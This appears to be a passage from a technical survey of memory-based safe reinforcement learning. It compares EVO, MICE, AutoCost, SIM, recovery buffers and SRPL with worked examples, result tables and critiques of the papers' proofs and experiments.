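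At 50 steps per second, the critic gave 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground, compared with 0.24 for SafeFall, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. The error rates may be unreliable, because Ju and colleagues also report an overall accuracy of only 55 to 62 per cent for both predictors, which is too low to be consistent with those rates.

Of the horizons tested (1, 10, 25 and 50), H = 25 was the most reliable. At H = 1 the shield often acted too late, much as intrinsic fear did on Cart-Pole with a short radius. At H = 50 the critic was harder to train and the shield intervened too much, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate.

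These results support the system as a whole, but Ju and colleagues did not test it without the unsafe buffer, so it is unknown how much the stored failures contributed.

### Replaying rare high-cost samples

*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents EVO, a method designed for agents with a cost threshold. EVO uses a policy's rare, very high-cost episodes to set a safety margin and to decide which samples to replay.

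To set the margin, EVO takes the samples with above-average cumulative cost and measures how far each exceeds the average. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses, a standard statistical model of extreme values with a scale σ and a shape ξ. The margin is

m = (σ/ξ) [ (1 − ν/q)^(−ξ) − 1 ]

where q is the share of samples above the average and ν sets how far into the tail the margin reaches. EVO then applies a CPO update with the constraint J_C + m ≤ d. For example, with σ = 5, ξ = 0.2, q = 0.4 and ν = 0.2, the margin is about 3.7, so at d = 25 the average cost has to stay below about 21.3.

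EVO raises ν when the average cost exceeds d and lowers it when the average cost is below d, which is the same kind of update used for the Lagrange multiplier. If the average cost stays below d for long enough, ν falls to zero and the margin disappears.

To choose which samples to replay, EVO fits one distribution to high costs and another to high rewards. Each sample's priority is the sum of its positions in the two distributions, and EVO replays samples in proportion to priority. A sample at 0.95 for cost and 0.05 for reward has a priority of 1, so EVO replays it five times as often as one at 0.1 for both.

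EVO also reuses samples from older policies to fit the distributions. It multiplies each old cost by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the current policy is a tenth as likely as the old one to take an action that led to a cost of 60, EVO counts the cost as 6. The tail estimate therefore gives less weight to dangers as the agent learns to avoid them, whereas a danger buffer does the opposite.

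Gao and colleagues tested EVO on eight navigation and speed tasks with d = 25, using ten million steps and six training runs per method. In the navigation tasks, EVO quickly brought its cost below the threshold and kept it there, with a return close to CPO's. They also divided each method's average return by its violation rate plus a small constant, then scaled the results so that the five methods' scores sum to 1. On PointGoal1, EVO scored 0.275, Sauté RL 0.192 and CPO 0.175. EVO scored highest on seven of the eight tasks, and on the eighth it scored 0.213 to Sauté RL's 0.214.

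The proof that EVO can avoid all violations does not explain these results, because it requires a margin at least as large as the possible error in CPO's cost prediction. With the typical settings used earlier for CPO's guarantee, that error can reach 140, and no policy can meet a threshold of 25 with a margin of 140.

### When more frequent replay helps

EVO performed worse when Gao and colleagues removed its replay priorities. Lipton and colleagues, however, found that replaying catastrophes more often did not improve a DQN, though they mention this only briefly and give no figures. Differences between the two methods could explain the conflicting results.

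In a DQN, extra training on catastrophes changes the same parameters that predict ordinary rewards, and a small error in those predictions can change which action looks best. EVO has separate value networks for reward and cost, and its trust region limits how much each update can change the policy. It also updates the policy on fresh episodes, so replay can affect the policy only indirectly.

The samples differ too. The DQN learns from a fatal transition about the last action before death, which may come too late to change the outcome. EVO ranks samples by cumulative cost, so it can also favour the steps that led up to the unsafe ones. An agent with a cost threshold of 25 also continues to produce unsafe steps, while the player in Adventure Seeker may stop dying until it forgets the danger.

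It is also unclear which part of EVO's replay helped, because it prioritises both high rewards and high costs, and the test removed both priorities at once.

Prioritized replay may still work with Q-learning if it is used to train a separate safety estimate. In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate whether an action can lead to an unsafe state, and replay the samples on which this estimate is most wrong. They use the estimate to rule out actions before a Q-learning agent chooses among the rest. They report nearly the highest achievable safety in driving and control tasks.

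Intrinsic fear fits this explanation, since catastrophes that did not help when replayed to the DQN were useful for training a separate fear model. A designer who stores unsafe experiences should therefore use them first to train a cost critic or another predictor of danger. Replaying them without any safety signal may even be harmful. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), ordinary experience replay reduced forgetting but led to a higher total cost than the safe methods did.

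### Remembering how to recover

A memory of failures shows the agent what to avoid, but not how to escape danger. In *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021) store successful escapes instead. Their method needs a graded cost, such as one based on the distance to the nearest obstacle. A cost of 1 is a failure, and a cost of 0.5 or more counts as danger.

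1. When an action takes the agent from danger to safety in one step, the algorithm stores the action, its reward and the relevant features of the state.
2. After each episode, it groups the stored escapes by similarity.
3. When the agent is in danger again, the algorithm finds the group that best matches the current state.
4. If the policy's action is already in that group, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the action in the group that earned the most reward.

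The next table gives total failures during training, relative to the worst method on each task. Hsu and colleagues also adapted intrinsic fear to these tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lag | PPO-Lag with recovery buffer | Intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Push a box | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Survive moving traps | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Push a block with a robot arm | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
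| Turn a pen in a robot hand | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Turn an egg in a robot hand | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Adding the recovery buffer reduced failures on every task except the pen. Intrinsic fear had the fewest failures on the first two tasks, but on the goal task it also had the lowest reward. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the fear radius, which makes the agent treat every state shortly before a past failure as if it always led to one. The comparison is inexact because intrinsic fear used different learning algorithms from PPO-Lag.

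The recovery buffer did not make the agents safe, and with plain PPO the failure rate on the goal task was still 0.45 at the end of training. The one-step rule is a clear weakness. If a fast robot has to brake for five steps to get out of danger, the algorithm stores only the fifth step, even though the first four made the escape possible. Hsu and colleagues suggest storing short sequences of actions instead.

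### Labelling whole episodes good or bad

*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) introduces SIM, which stores complete episodes so that it doesn't have to estimate the future cost of each state. SIM labels an episode good if its cost is at most d and its return reaches a chosen level. An episode is bad if its cost exceeds d or its return is below a second, lower level.

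SIM trains a classifier to distinguish steps in bad episodes from steps in good episodes and in the current policy's behaviour. It then rewards the policy for steps that look unlike those in bad episodes. A harmless step in a bad episode does little damage to training if it is also common in good episodes, because the classifier compares how often each step occurs in both.

A small example shows how this can improve both reward and cost. A policy chooses among four routes:

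| Route | Return | Cost | Original probability | Probability without the bad route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bad) | 3 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

Dropping the first route raises the average return from 3.5 to 3.6 and lowers the average cost from about 1.83 to 1.4. Hoang and colleagues prove that removing episodes with below-average return and a cost above d never lowers a feasible policy's average return or raises its average cost. The proof assumes that some policy can avoid those episodes while keeping the others in the same proportions.

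However, the labels apply d to each episode, not to the average. Like Sauté RL, SIM would therefore make the delivery agent take the long route every time at d = 25, which is too cautious if only the average matters.

In six Safety Gym tasks with a cost limit of 18, SIM had the highest return of the constrained methods while staying within the limit. It started from a policy trained with PPO-Lag at a looser limit of 28, which supplied more high-reward episodes, both good and bad, and may account for some of its advantage. In tests on two tasks, SIM did worse when it used only the good or only the bad episodes.

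SIM can also learn when the cost function is unknown, if someone can label which episodes broke the limit. But it needs enough good episodes to imitate. When Hoang and colleagues started it from six random policies on PointPush, one run never reached a high return. Basing the threshold for a good return on the agent's recent episodes fixed that run, although a fixed threshold worked better when the agent could reach it. Neither choice helps if the limit d is so strict that almost no episode meets it.

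## Adding a cost near remembered unsafe states

An agent can also compare its current state with stored unsafe states and treat a close match as costly. Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) does this for agents with a cost threshold. It adds an intrinsic cost, based on the agent's memory, to the extrinsic cost from the environment. Gao and colleagues presented MICE at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, in the same work in which they measured underestimated costs in CPO and PID Lagrangian.

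### From remembered states to a cost

MICE computes the intrinsic cost as follows:

1. It stores the states in which the environment charged a positive cost. The memory holds only states that the previous iteration's policy visited.
2. It multiplies each state, which is a long list of sensor readings, by a matrix of random numbers to get a shorter list. This random projection roughly preserves the distances between states.
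3. For each state in the training data, it finds the ten nearest states in memory.
4. It turns the distance l to each neighbour into a similarity, K = ξ/(l² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001.
5. It adds the ten similarities and takes the square root, which gives the intrinsic cost cᴵ.

Gao and colleagues took the similarity formula for MICE from Never Give Up, a method that encourages exploration. Never Give Up uses the summed similarity as a rough count of earlier visits to a state and rewards the agent for going where the count is low. MICE counts only visits to unsafe states and adds a cost where the count is high.

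The next table shows the result when all ten neighbours are equally far away.

| Squared distance l² | Similarity K | Intrinsic cost cᴵ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Gao and colleagues then normalise these intrinsic cost values to keep training stable, but they do not give the formula.

The sum works like a count, so a danger the agent has met only once adds less cost than one it has met often. A state that exactly matches one remembered state, with the other nine neighbours at l² = 1, has an intrinsic cost of about 1, compared with 3.16 for a state with ten exact matches.

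The formula also leaves out the size of the remembered cost. For example, the delivery agent can cut the corner for a reward of 0.1 and a cost of 0.2, and this corner enters the memory alongside the cluttered yard. If MICE adds an intrinsic cost of 2 there, cutting the corner is worthwhile only when λ is below about 0.045, whereas before it was worthwhile below 0.5. At λ = 0.15, where the two delivery routes are equally attractive, the agent would stop cutting the corner.

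### From the cost to the policy

The intrinsic cost enters the target that trains the cost critic:

target = c + βcᴵ + γ Q_C(s′, a′)

where β sets the weight of the memory. Each prediction depends on the one after it, so the added cost also raises the estimates for earlier states. An addition of 0.5 at one state raises the prediction five steps earlier by 0.5 × 0.99⁵, or about 0.48. The designer therefore does not have to choose how many steps before an accident count as dangerous, as with the fear radius.

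Too much added cost would make the critic overestimate, so MICE adjusts β:

β′ = max{ γⁿ(β − αb/cᴵ), 0 }

Here b is the critic's estimate minus the true future cost, α is the step size and n is the number of updates so far. If we ignore the factor γⁿ for now, multiplying both sides by cᴵ shows that each update changes the added cost βcᴵ by −αb. Suppose the added cost is 0.5 and α is 0.1. The added cost then falls to 0.3 if the critic's estimate is too high by 2, and rises to 0.7 if it is too low by 2.

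The true future cost is unknown, so Gao and colleagues estimate it from the discounted cost of episodes collected with the current policy. MICE uses the memory to determine where it can add cost and, separately, the measured error to determine how much to add.

The formula for β was derived for a single transition. If a program shares one β across all states, dividing by cᴵ could turn a small correction at one state into a large change in the added cost at another. In the example, the correction αb is 0.2. At a state with an intrinsic cost of 0.1, this changes β by 2, which would change the added cost by 4 at a state with an intrinsic cost of 2.

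Gao and colleagues built two versions of MICE. MICE-CPO includes the intrinsic cost both when it predicts whether a new policy will stay within the threshold d and when it computes a recovery step. MICE-PIDLag adds the predicted change in cost, including the intrinsic cost, to the measured average before it updates the multiplier λ. λ can therefore rise when the new policy is likely to return to remembered unsafe states, even if the measured cost is still below d.

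### A threshold that tightens locally

For the version of the problem with a trust region, Gao and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of the updated policy:

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d − I + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

This is CPO's bound with d − I in place of d, where I is the new policy's total discounted intrinsic cost, weighted by β. The effective threshold is close to d if the new policy stays away from remembered unsafe states, and falls if it returns to them.

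Suppose MICE adds an intrinsic cost of 10 to each of the delivery agent's trips through the yard, which truly cost 40. The agent treats each trip as costing 50 and takes the short route with probability p = 25/50 = 0.5. The average intrinsic cost, I, is 5, the true average cost is 20, and the return falls from 7.75 to 7. An agent that avoids the yard has an I of zero, so it could still take risks elsewhere up to the full limit of 25, as long as they do not resemble anything in memory.

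The added cost is useful if the critic underestimates the yard's cost. If the critic predicts 30 per trip, the agent chooses p = 0.83 and incurs an average cost of 33. Adding 10 raises the prediction to 40, and the agent chooses the correct p of 0.625. The same addition can correct an error or cause excessive caution, depending on how accurate the critic already is.

The scale of the distances determines how local this effect is. At longer distances, the intrinsic cost is roughly 0.1/l, so doubling the distance only halves it. An agent that stayed at a distance of 1 from its remembered states would incur an intrinsic cost of 0.1 at every step. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, I would equal 10 before normalisation, four times the discounted equivalent of the usual threshold. Every policy would then appear to violate the constraint, even those that never go near a hazard. Normalisation and a falling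 β may prevent this, but a designer should check the intrinsic cost in ordinary safe states before relying on it.

The bound does not guarantee safety in practice. MICE uses the same trust region size and discount factor as the earlier example for CPO, in which the last term was 140. Subtracting a few units from d makes little difference to a bound that loose. The proof also computes I on the states the old policy visited, so the result is accurate for the new policy only if the two policies are similar.

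### A recent memory

Gao and colleagues named their store after flashbulb memory, people's vivid recall of shocking events. But they keep only the unsafe states from the previous iteration's policy, so that the memory matches the agent's current behaviour. A permanent memory would keep penalizing the agent for states that it has since learned to pass through safely.

At d = 25, a short memory may be enough, because each batch still contains hundreds of unsafe steps. When d is close to zero, the memory empties as the agent becomes safe. The intrinsic cost then disappears, and what the agent learned about the danger remains only in the networks' parameters. Under these conditions, the agents that Lipton and colleagues studied forgot a danger and returned to it.

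Rare dangers are a problem at any threshold. If one kind of collision happens once in 50 batches, it is in memory for only one policy update in 50. Gao and colleagues suggest that the memory helps with catastrophic forgetting, but with this storage rule it can only help with dangers the agent still meets regularly. Keeping a few old examples of each kind of accident would address this, but could penalize the agent in states it can now handle safely.

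They also propose two changes for real machines. When collecting unsafe states is too expensive, as in driving, the designer could fill the memory from existing data. If the cost signal is noisy, the designer could store states whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold, instead of every state with a positive cost. This second change would need accurate estimates of future cost, because a critic that underestimates cost could cause the rule to leave out the states that most need to be in memory.

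### How quickly the added cost vanishes

Gao and colleagues also prove that the cost critic converges to the correct values. An intrinsic cost that stayed positive would make the critic converge to values that are too high, so the proof requires βcᴵ to shrink to zero. The factor γⁿ in the update for β ensures this.

Taken as written, the formula makes β shrink extremely fast. It multiplies β by γ at the first update, by γ² at the second and by γ³ at the third, so that after n updates with no estimation error

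β = β₁ γ^(n(n+1)/2)

where β₁ is the initial weight. With γ = 0.99, 58 per cent of β remains after ten updates, 12 per cent after 20 and less than 1 per cent after 30. Continued underestimation could not keep β high for long either, because the formula multiplies each upward correction by γⁿ as well. By update 460, only about 1 per cent of a correction would survive.

A run of ten million steps in batches of 30,000 has about 333 policy updates. If n is the number of policy updates, the memory has almost no influence after the first tenth of training. If n is the number of critic updates, which are far more frequent, the memory's influence could end within the first batch.

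Gao and colleagues may have meant γⁿ as the total reduction after n updates. In that case, 74 per cent of β would remain after 30 updates and about 3.5 per cent after 333. That gradual decline over the whole run would fit better with a method meant to prevent violations throughout training. Their code is public, so anyone who uses MICE can check which schedule the code follows and record βcᴵ during training.

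Under either schedule, the two theoretical results conflict. The bound on violations is tighter than CPO's only while I is positive, but the convergence proof requires the intrinsic cost, and therefore I, to vanish. MICE can offer extra protection early in training and an accurate critic later, but the proofs do not guarantee both at once.

The convergence proof also assumes a finite number of states, a table with an entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to every pair, including the unsafe ones. The experiments use neural networks instead of a table, and an agent that explores safely should avoid many of the unsafe pairs. Even under these assumptions, the theorem covers only the accuracy of the cost critic and does not show that the policy becomes optimal.

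### MICE against other constrained methods

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight tasks with d = 25, using ten million steps and six training runs per method. Four were navigation tasks, with the Point and Car robots in Goal and Circle, and four were running tasks with a speed limit. The main comparison included PID Lagrangian, Sauté RL, Simmer and CUP, a projection method similar to PCPO.

The results are mostly learning curves, without a table of final returns and costs, so the improvement is hard to quantify. In the navigation tasks, MICE violated the constraint much less than the other methods, with a similar or higher return. In the speed tasks, its average cost stayed below the threshold throughout training. MICE kept to the constraint about as well as Sauté RL and Simmer, which are designed to be strict, and earned more reward.

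Gao and colleagues describe this result on the speed tasks as zero constraint violations, but the phrase refers to the average cost, not individual unsafe steps. They also describe the plotted costs as discounted, while 25 is the usual limit for undiscounted costs. If the costs were in fact discounted, the limit was about ten times looser than usual.

Comparing each version of MICE with the algorithm it builds on gives clearer evidence, because the two differ in fewer ways. MICE-CPO and MICE-PIDLag satisfied the constraint better than plain CPO and PID Lagrangian, generally with a similar or higher return. CPO earned more than MICE-CPO in CarGoal1, and PID Lagrangian earned more than MICE-PIDLag in the Ant speed task, but CPO and PID Lagrangian exceeded the threshold in those tasks. Gao and colleagues rightly point out that a higher return does not make a policy better if it violates the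 constraint. These cases still don't show how much of the lost reward was due to the constraint itself and how much to unnecessary caution.

MICE also did better than CPO on PointButton1 and CarButton1, where it violated the constraint less and earned a comparable return.

On PointGoal1, Gao and colleagues repeated the training with thresholds of 0, 15 and 25. MICE adjusted its cost to each threshold, including the strict limit of 0. This suggests the memory does not push the agent to one fixed level of caution. However, the test covered only one task, and it provides little evidence about whether the memory would protect an agent against rare accidents once the agent had become safe.

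### Does the memory itself help?

Any method that raises the estimated cost might reduce violations by making the agent more cautious everywhere. To test this explanation, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants lowered the return. Violations were more frequent with a constant of 5 than with 3, so adding more to the cost estimate does not always make an agent safer.

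A constant is a poor substitute because it raises the predicted cost of dangerous and safe actions equally, so the agent learns nothing from it about where to be careful. With γ = 0.99 and an episode that never ends, adding 5 to the critic's cost at every step raises every state's predicted cost by 500. That puts predicted cost far above any reasonable threshold, which can push the algorithm into reducing cost even when that lowers reward. This could explain the lower returns, although it does not explain why adding 5 did worse than adding 3.

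The constants were also very large compared with the intrinsic cost. With ten neighbours, the intrinsic cost before normalisation can't exceed 3.16, which it reaches only when all ten match the current state exactly. Even the smallest constant therefore added about as much cost in every state as MICE could add in the most dangerous one. A better control would fill the memory with randomly chosen states and scale the resulting intrinsic cost to the same average as in MICE. If MICE still did better, the advantage would have to come from remembering which states were unsafe.

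Gao and colleagues also compared MICE with the PID Lagrangian agent that used two cost critics. MICE brought the error closer to zero, violated the constraint less and earned more reward.

This comparison also does not isolate the effect of the memory. MICE measures the critic's error and uses it to adjust β, so part of its accuracy comes from this feedback, which the pair of critics lacked. It would be useful to test the memory with β held fixed, and the feedback without the memory, for example by adding the measured error directly to the critic's predictions.

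The average error can also be near zero when the estimates for individual states are wrong. MICE might overestimate the cost near hazards and underestimate it elsewhere. That could help the agent avoid hazards, but the critic would be inaccurate. Measuring the error separately near remembered states and far from them would show whether this is happening.

### The number of neighbours and the computing cost

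Agents committed fewer violations when the method used more neighbours. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the extra information from memory. But more neighbours also increase the intrinsic cost, because the formula adds their similarities without dividing by their number. Ten exact matches give a cost of 3.16, and 40 would give 6.32. Unless the normalisation removes this difference, part of the improvement may come from a larger penalty. Gao and colleagues chose ten neighbours for all tasks as a compromise between safety, return and computing time.

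MICE compares every state in a batch with every state in memory. With 30,000 steps in a batch and 750 states in memory, this takes 22.5 million distance calculations per batch, or about 7.5 billion over 333 batches. The number of calculations grows with the number of unsafe steps, so it is highest when the agent is least safe. If the memory were permanent, this number would keep growing throughout training.

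The random projection reduces the computation needed for each comparison. For example, if it shortens a state from 60 numbers to 10, calculating a distance takes about a sixth of the work. In the experiments, adding the projection substantially reduced training time without lowering the return or increasing violations. Gao and colleagues trained on a single consumer graphics card, so the method does not require extensive hardware for tasks of this size.

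### Searching for a cost function with AutoCost

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) had already used an intrinsic cost to make constrained agents safer, but it has no memory of particular states. It searches for a small neural network that assigns an extra cost to whatever the robot's sensors detect.

He and colleagues wanted agents that took no unsafe steps. CPO and PPO-Lag both failed to achieve this with a cost threshold of d = 0, so the researchers first tried a negative threshold. At d = −1, CPO stopped incurring costs but lost much of its return, while PPO-Lag behaved much as it had at d = 0. A negative threshold is impossible to meet, so CPO always optimizes for lower cost, wherever the robot is. An intrinsic cost is supposed to avoid this kind of general tightening.

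Another experiment added a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard. PPO-Lag then came close to zero cost with a satisfactory return. CPO quickly reached zero cost, but its return suffered. The same cost function can therefore suit one training algorithm and make another too cautious.

AutoCost automates the search for a function that works with both:

1. It creates 50 small networks with random parameters. Each has only 41 parameters and turns eight readings of nearby obstacles into a cost between 0 and 1.
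2. It trains one CPO agent and one PPO-Lag agent with each network's output added to the environment's cost.
3. It ranks the networks by the extrinsic cost of the trained agents and keeps the best 10 per cent. If more than 10 per cent achieve zero cost, it keeps those whose agents earned the most reward.
4. It changes the parameters of the chosen networks at random to create the next generation, and repeats the process.

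He and colleagues ran the search on one task, where the Point robot must reach goals among hazards. The best network assigned extra cost to positions next to a hazard, in effect surrounding the hazard with a safety margin. They then used the same network, without further search, in tasks with boxes to push, fixed pillars and other robots. Each test used five training runs.

With the Point and Car robots, PPO-Lag and CPO both reached zero extrinsic cost, but the intrinsic cost also lowered their returns. With the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lag reached zero cost, but CPO did not learn the task well enough to earn meaningful reward, with or without the intrinsic cost.

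The sum of extrinsic and intrinsic cost never reached zero on the original task, even though the extrinsic cost did. The agents were safe but still violated the training constraint, so the algorithm kept pushing them to reduce cost. This is acceptable if a single unsafe step would be a disaster. At a positive threshold such as 25, however, a permanent intrinsic cost would use up part of the budget even after the critic became accurate. MICE's adjustable β is meant to prevent this.

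He and colleagues compared their network with a hand-designed safety margin. A margin three times the normal size also led to zero cost, but the agents earned much less reward than with the network. Designing the margin by hand requires knowing the size and position of each hazard, whereas the network uses only sensor readings. The network's inputs also omit irrelevant information, such as the direction of the goal. MICE compares complete states, so two equally dangerous approaches to a hazard can look different because the goal lies in another direction.

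AutoCost's search took 54.1 hours, compared with 3.8 hours for an ordinary training run on the same task, even though half of each generation trained in parallel. Each generation also requires 100 agents to learn from scratch, and all of them may incur costs while learning. AutoCost is therefore suited to a simulator, while MICE builds its memory during a single training run. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E2CFD*, consider this kind of evolutionary search inefficient and instead have a language model write candidate cost functions.

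### Evidence from outside the MICE team

No independent replication of MICE appears to have been published. Li and colleagues, who found that off-policy agents underestimate costs, describe MICE as a way to make the critic overestimate risk near unsafe states. They note that it was built for on-policy methods, which learn from newly collected data, but could in principle work off-policy.

There is a good case for adapting MICE to off-policy agents, since the evidence that underestimating costs causes violations is stronger for them. But the adaptation would need more than a larger memory. MICE uses a trust region to keep the new policy close to the one that supplied the remembered states, and many off-policy algorithms don't have one. MICE also needs fresh episodes from the current policy to measure the critic's error and adjust β. If it used old episodes from a replay buffer, it would compare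 the critic's estimates with the costs of earlier, possibly more dangerous policies, and could keep β too high after the agent had learned to behave safely.

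## Telling risky states from safe ones to avoid excessive caution

Intrinsic fear and MICE keep an agent away from remembered dangers by penalizing similar states. Early in training, however, the agent's network may not distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. Penalizing a dangerous state then lowers the predicted value of safe states too, and the agent can learn to avoid nearly everything, including states it must pass through to earn reward.

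### How early penalties spread

Suppose a robot is crossing an island and loses 10 points if it falls into the water. A random move from a shore cell ends in the water one time in four, for an average loss of 2.5 points, while a random move inland loses nothing. If a third of the cells visited so far are on the shore and the network can't distinguish them from inland cells, it predicts a loss of about 0.8 points everywhere. A robot that has not yet found the goal has no reward to offset this loss, so the best policy its data support is to move back and forth between two cells where it has never fallen in.

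The agent then collects all its new data from those two cells, so nothing corrects its predictions for the rest of the island, and its caution from early failures can last indefinitely. A high Lagrange multiplier also makes an agent cautious, but with a positive cost threshold d, the multiplier falls again once the cost drops below d.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) attributes much of this caution to primacy bias, a tendency of neural networks to fit their earliest experience so closely that they learn poorly from later experience. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) demonstrated this bias with a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers collected 100 data points, updated the agent 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million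 new transitions.

In a second experiment, a new agent with fresh networks received the replay buffer of an agent that had performed poorly because of too many updates per step. The new agent learned quickly, so the stored data were good enough, but the old networks could not learn from them.

A designer can run the same test on an overly cautious agent by training a fresh network on the old buffer. If the fresh network learns to earn reward, the problem is in the old network. If it gets stuck too, the buffer probably lacks the necessary experience. This would be the case for the robot on the island, whose buffer contains no visit to the goal. Mani and colleagues use the term "primacy bias" for both problems. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that more recent research has moved from early overfitting to measurable causes, such as neurons that no longer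 respond.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay buffer. This raised the typical score of soft actor-critic from 501 to 656 across a set of control tasks. But a reset also erases what the network has learned about danger. When Mani and colleagues tried resets with a DQN, it failed significantly more often during training and performed little better.

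Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, reduce the risk from resetting agents by training several and resetting them one at a time. Each agent proposes an action, and the agent that has trained longest since its last reset rates the proposals. The system favours the highest-rated proposals, so it seldom follows an agent that has just been reset. In a test with a safety constraint, this method earned more reward than the original algorithm and violated the constraint less than ordinary resets did.

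### The Island Navigation experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced Island Navigation, a small grid in which a robot must reach a goal without entering the water. Entering the water breaks the robot and ends the episode. The environment also reports the robot's distance from the nearest water. Two standard agents learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times because neither could use the distance as a constraint.

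Mani and colleagues made four versions of the grid with different starting points, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode, so the agent could no longer succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. It saw a picture of the whole grid and received a large penalty for entering the water. They trained one DQN on the picture alone and another on the picture plus the number of moves to the nearest water.

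The DQN without the distance gave a low value to every state and soon stopped exploring. The task has no action for standing still, so the agent moved between two or three cells near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps. The DQN with the distance gave low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells three moves away. It explored much more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

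With the distance to water as an input, the network did not have to learn which patterns in the picture meant that water was near, although the picture already contained that information. A fall from one shore cell can then lower the value of other shore cells in all four versions without lowering the value of inland cells.

Early penalties do not always cause this much caution. The agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* fell in repeatedly and still solved the task, but they had only one layout to learn. The researchers also discarded the worst quarter of their training runs, which may have included agents that got stuck.

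### Predicting the steps to the next unsafe state

Most environments don't report the distance to danger, so Mani and colleagues' method, Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), learns to predict it:

1. After each episode, the algorithm labels every state with the number of steps until the next unsafe state. If none follows within a fixed horizon, the label is the horizon itself.
2. It stores the states and labels in a buffer.
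3. It trains a second network, the steps-to-cost model, to predict the label from the state. The output is a probability for each range of steps.
4. It adds these probabilities to the state that the policy receives as input, and trains the policy with an ordinary constrained algorithm such as CPO.

In the Safety Gym tasks, the horizon was 80 steps, divided into 20 ranges of four steps each. If a robot enters hazards only at steps 30 and 50 of an episode, the state at step 27 gets the label 3, the state at step 31 gets 19, and every state after step 50 gets 80.

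The model predicts probabilities because an average number of steps to a hazard can hide a nearby danger. Suppose one state is always 41 steps from a hazard. From another, the robot enters a hazard after two steps half the time and stays safe for the full 80 steps otherwise. Both states have an average label of 41, but the robot needs to be careful immediately only in the second.

SRPL changes neither the reward nor the cost, so the policy can still enter a risky state when the reward is worth the cost. If the model always predicts danger too early, the policy can learn to correct for the error, whereas the same error in a fear penalty would directly reduce the value of safe states. But the policy has to relearn how to respond to its input whenever the model changes. Mani and colleagues therefore update the model much less often than the policy when they use algorithms that update the policy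 at every step.

They describe the model as learning from all of the agent's experience, but the buffer has a fixed size and discards the oldest states first. They accept this so that the labels still suit the current policy. An agent that has avoided a danger for long enough may therefore lose its examples of that danger, as agents with ordinary replay buffers did in Lipton and colleagues' experiments.

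### CPO with and without SRPL

Mani and colleagues tested SRPL on two Safety Gym tasks, a driving task, and a task in which a robot hand turns a pen without dropping it. The results are averages over five training runs. The percentages below come from the figures in the table.

| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with SRPL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, return | 6.25 | 11.63 | +86% |
| PointGoal1, training cost per 100 steps | 1.61 | 1.49 | −7% |
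| PointButton1, return | 0.91 | 2.21 | +143% |
| PointButton1, training cost per 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.53 | −7% |
| Driving, success rate | 0.088 | 0.47 | +434% |
| Driving, total training cost | 2,715 | 1,997 | −26% |
| Robot hand, return | 4,154 | 7,176 | +73% |
| Robot hand, failures in training | 6,667 | 4,797 | −28% |

SRPL improved return or success much more than it reduced cost in the Safety Gym and driving tasks. The driving success rate was 0.47, with a large standard deviation of 0.34.

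Mani and colleagues report a 20 per cent reduction in cost for PointGoal1, although the fall from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps is 7 per cent. Their figure matches the reduction in cost above the threshold, which fell from 0.61 to 0.49 per 100 steps. They set the threshold at d = 10 for an episode of 1,000 steps, or 1 per 100 steps.

At 1.49 per 100 steps, the average cost per episode is about 15, still well above the threshold, so SRPL did not keep CPO within the threshold during training. The final policy may have had a lower cost, since this average covers all of training.

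The results with PID Lagrangian are clearer evidence that SRPL reduces excessive caution. On PointGoal1, adding SRPL raised its return from 2.96 to 7.31, while its training cost barely changed, from 1.09 to 1.07 unsafe steps per 100. The return with SRPL was also higher than plain CPO's, although CPO had a much higher cost.

SRPL also helped more when the agent's input was harder to interpret. When the agent received camera images instead of distance readings, adding SRPL raised CPO's return on PointGoal1 from 2.54 to 8.13. This fits the Island Navigation result, where the image contained all the information the agent needed but the network failed to extract it.

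### Which experience the model should learn from

Mani and colleagues compared SRPL with two simpler versions to find out which part of it mattered. The first gave the policy a single number, the current policy's expected likelihood of reaching an unsafe state. This did not improve CPO, probably because CPO's cost critic already provides that information. The second predicted the full set of probabilities but learned only from the current policy's episodes. It improved CPO, but less than SRPL, which also learns from earlier policies.

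Mani and colleagues give two reasons why older data helps. Earlier policies visited a wider range of states, and a model trained on data from many policies changes less with each policy update. The first reason matters most for an agent that has become too cautious, because its recent episodes contain few examples of the states it avoids.

In the driving task, narrower ranges of steps gave better results. A longer horizon helped up to about 50 steps, after which the benefit levelled off.

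### Moving the model from Button to Goal

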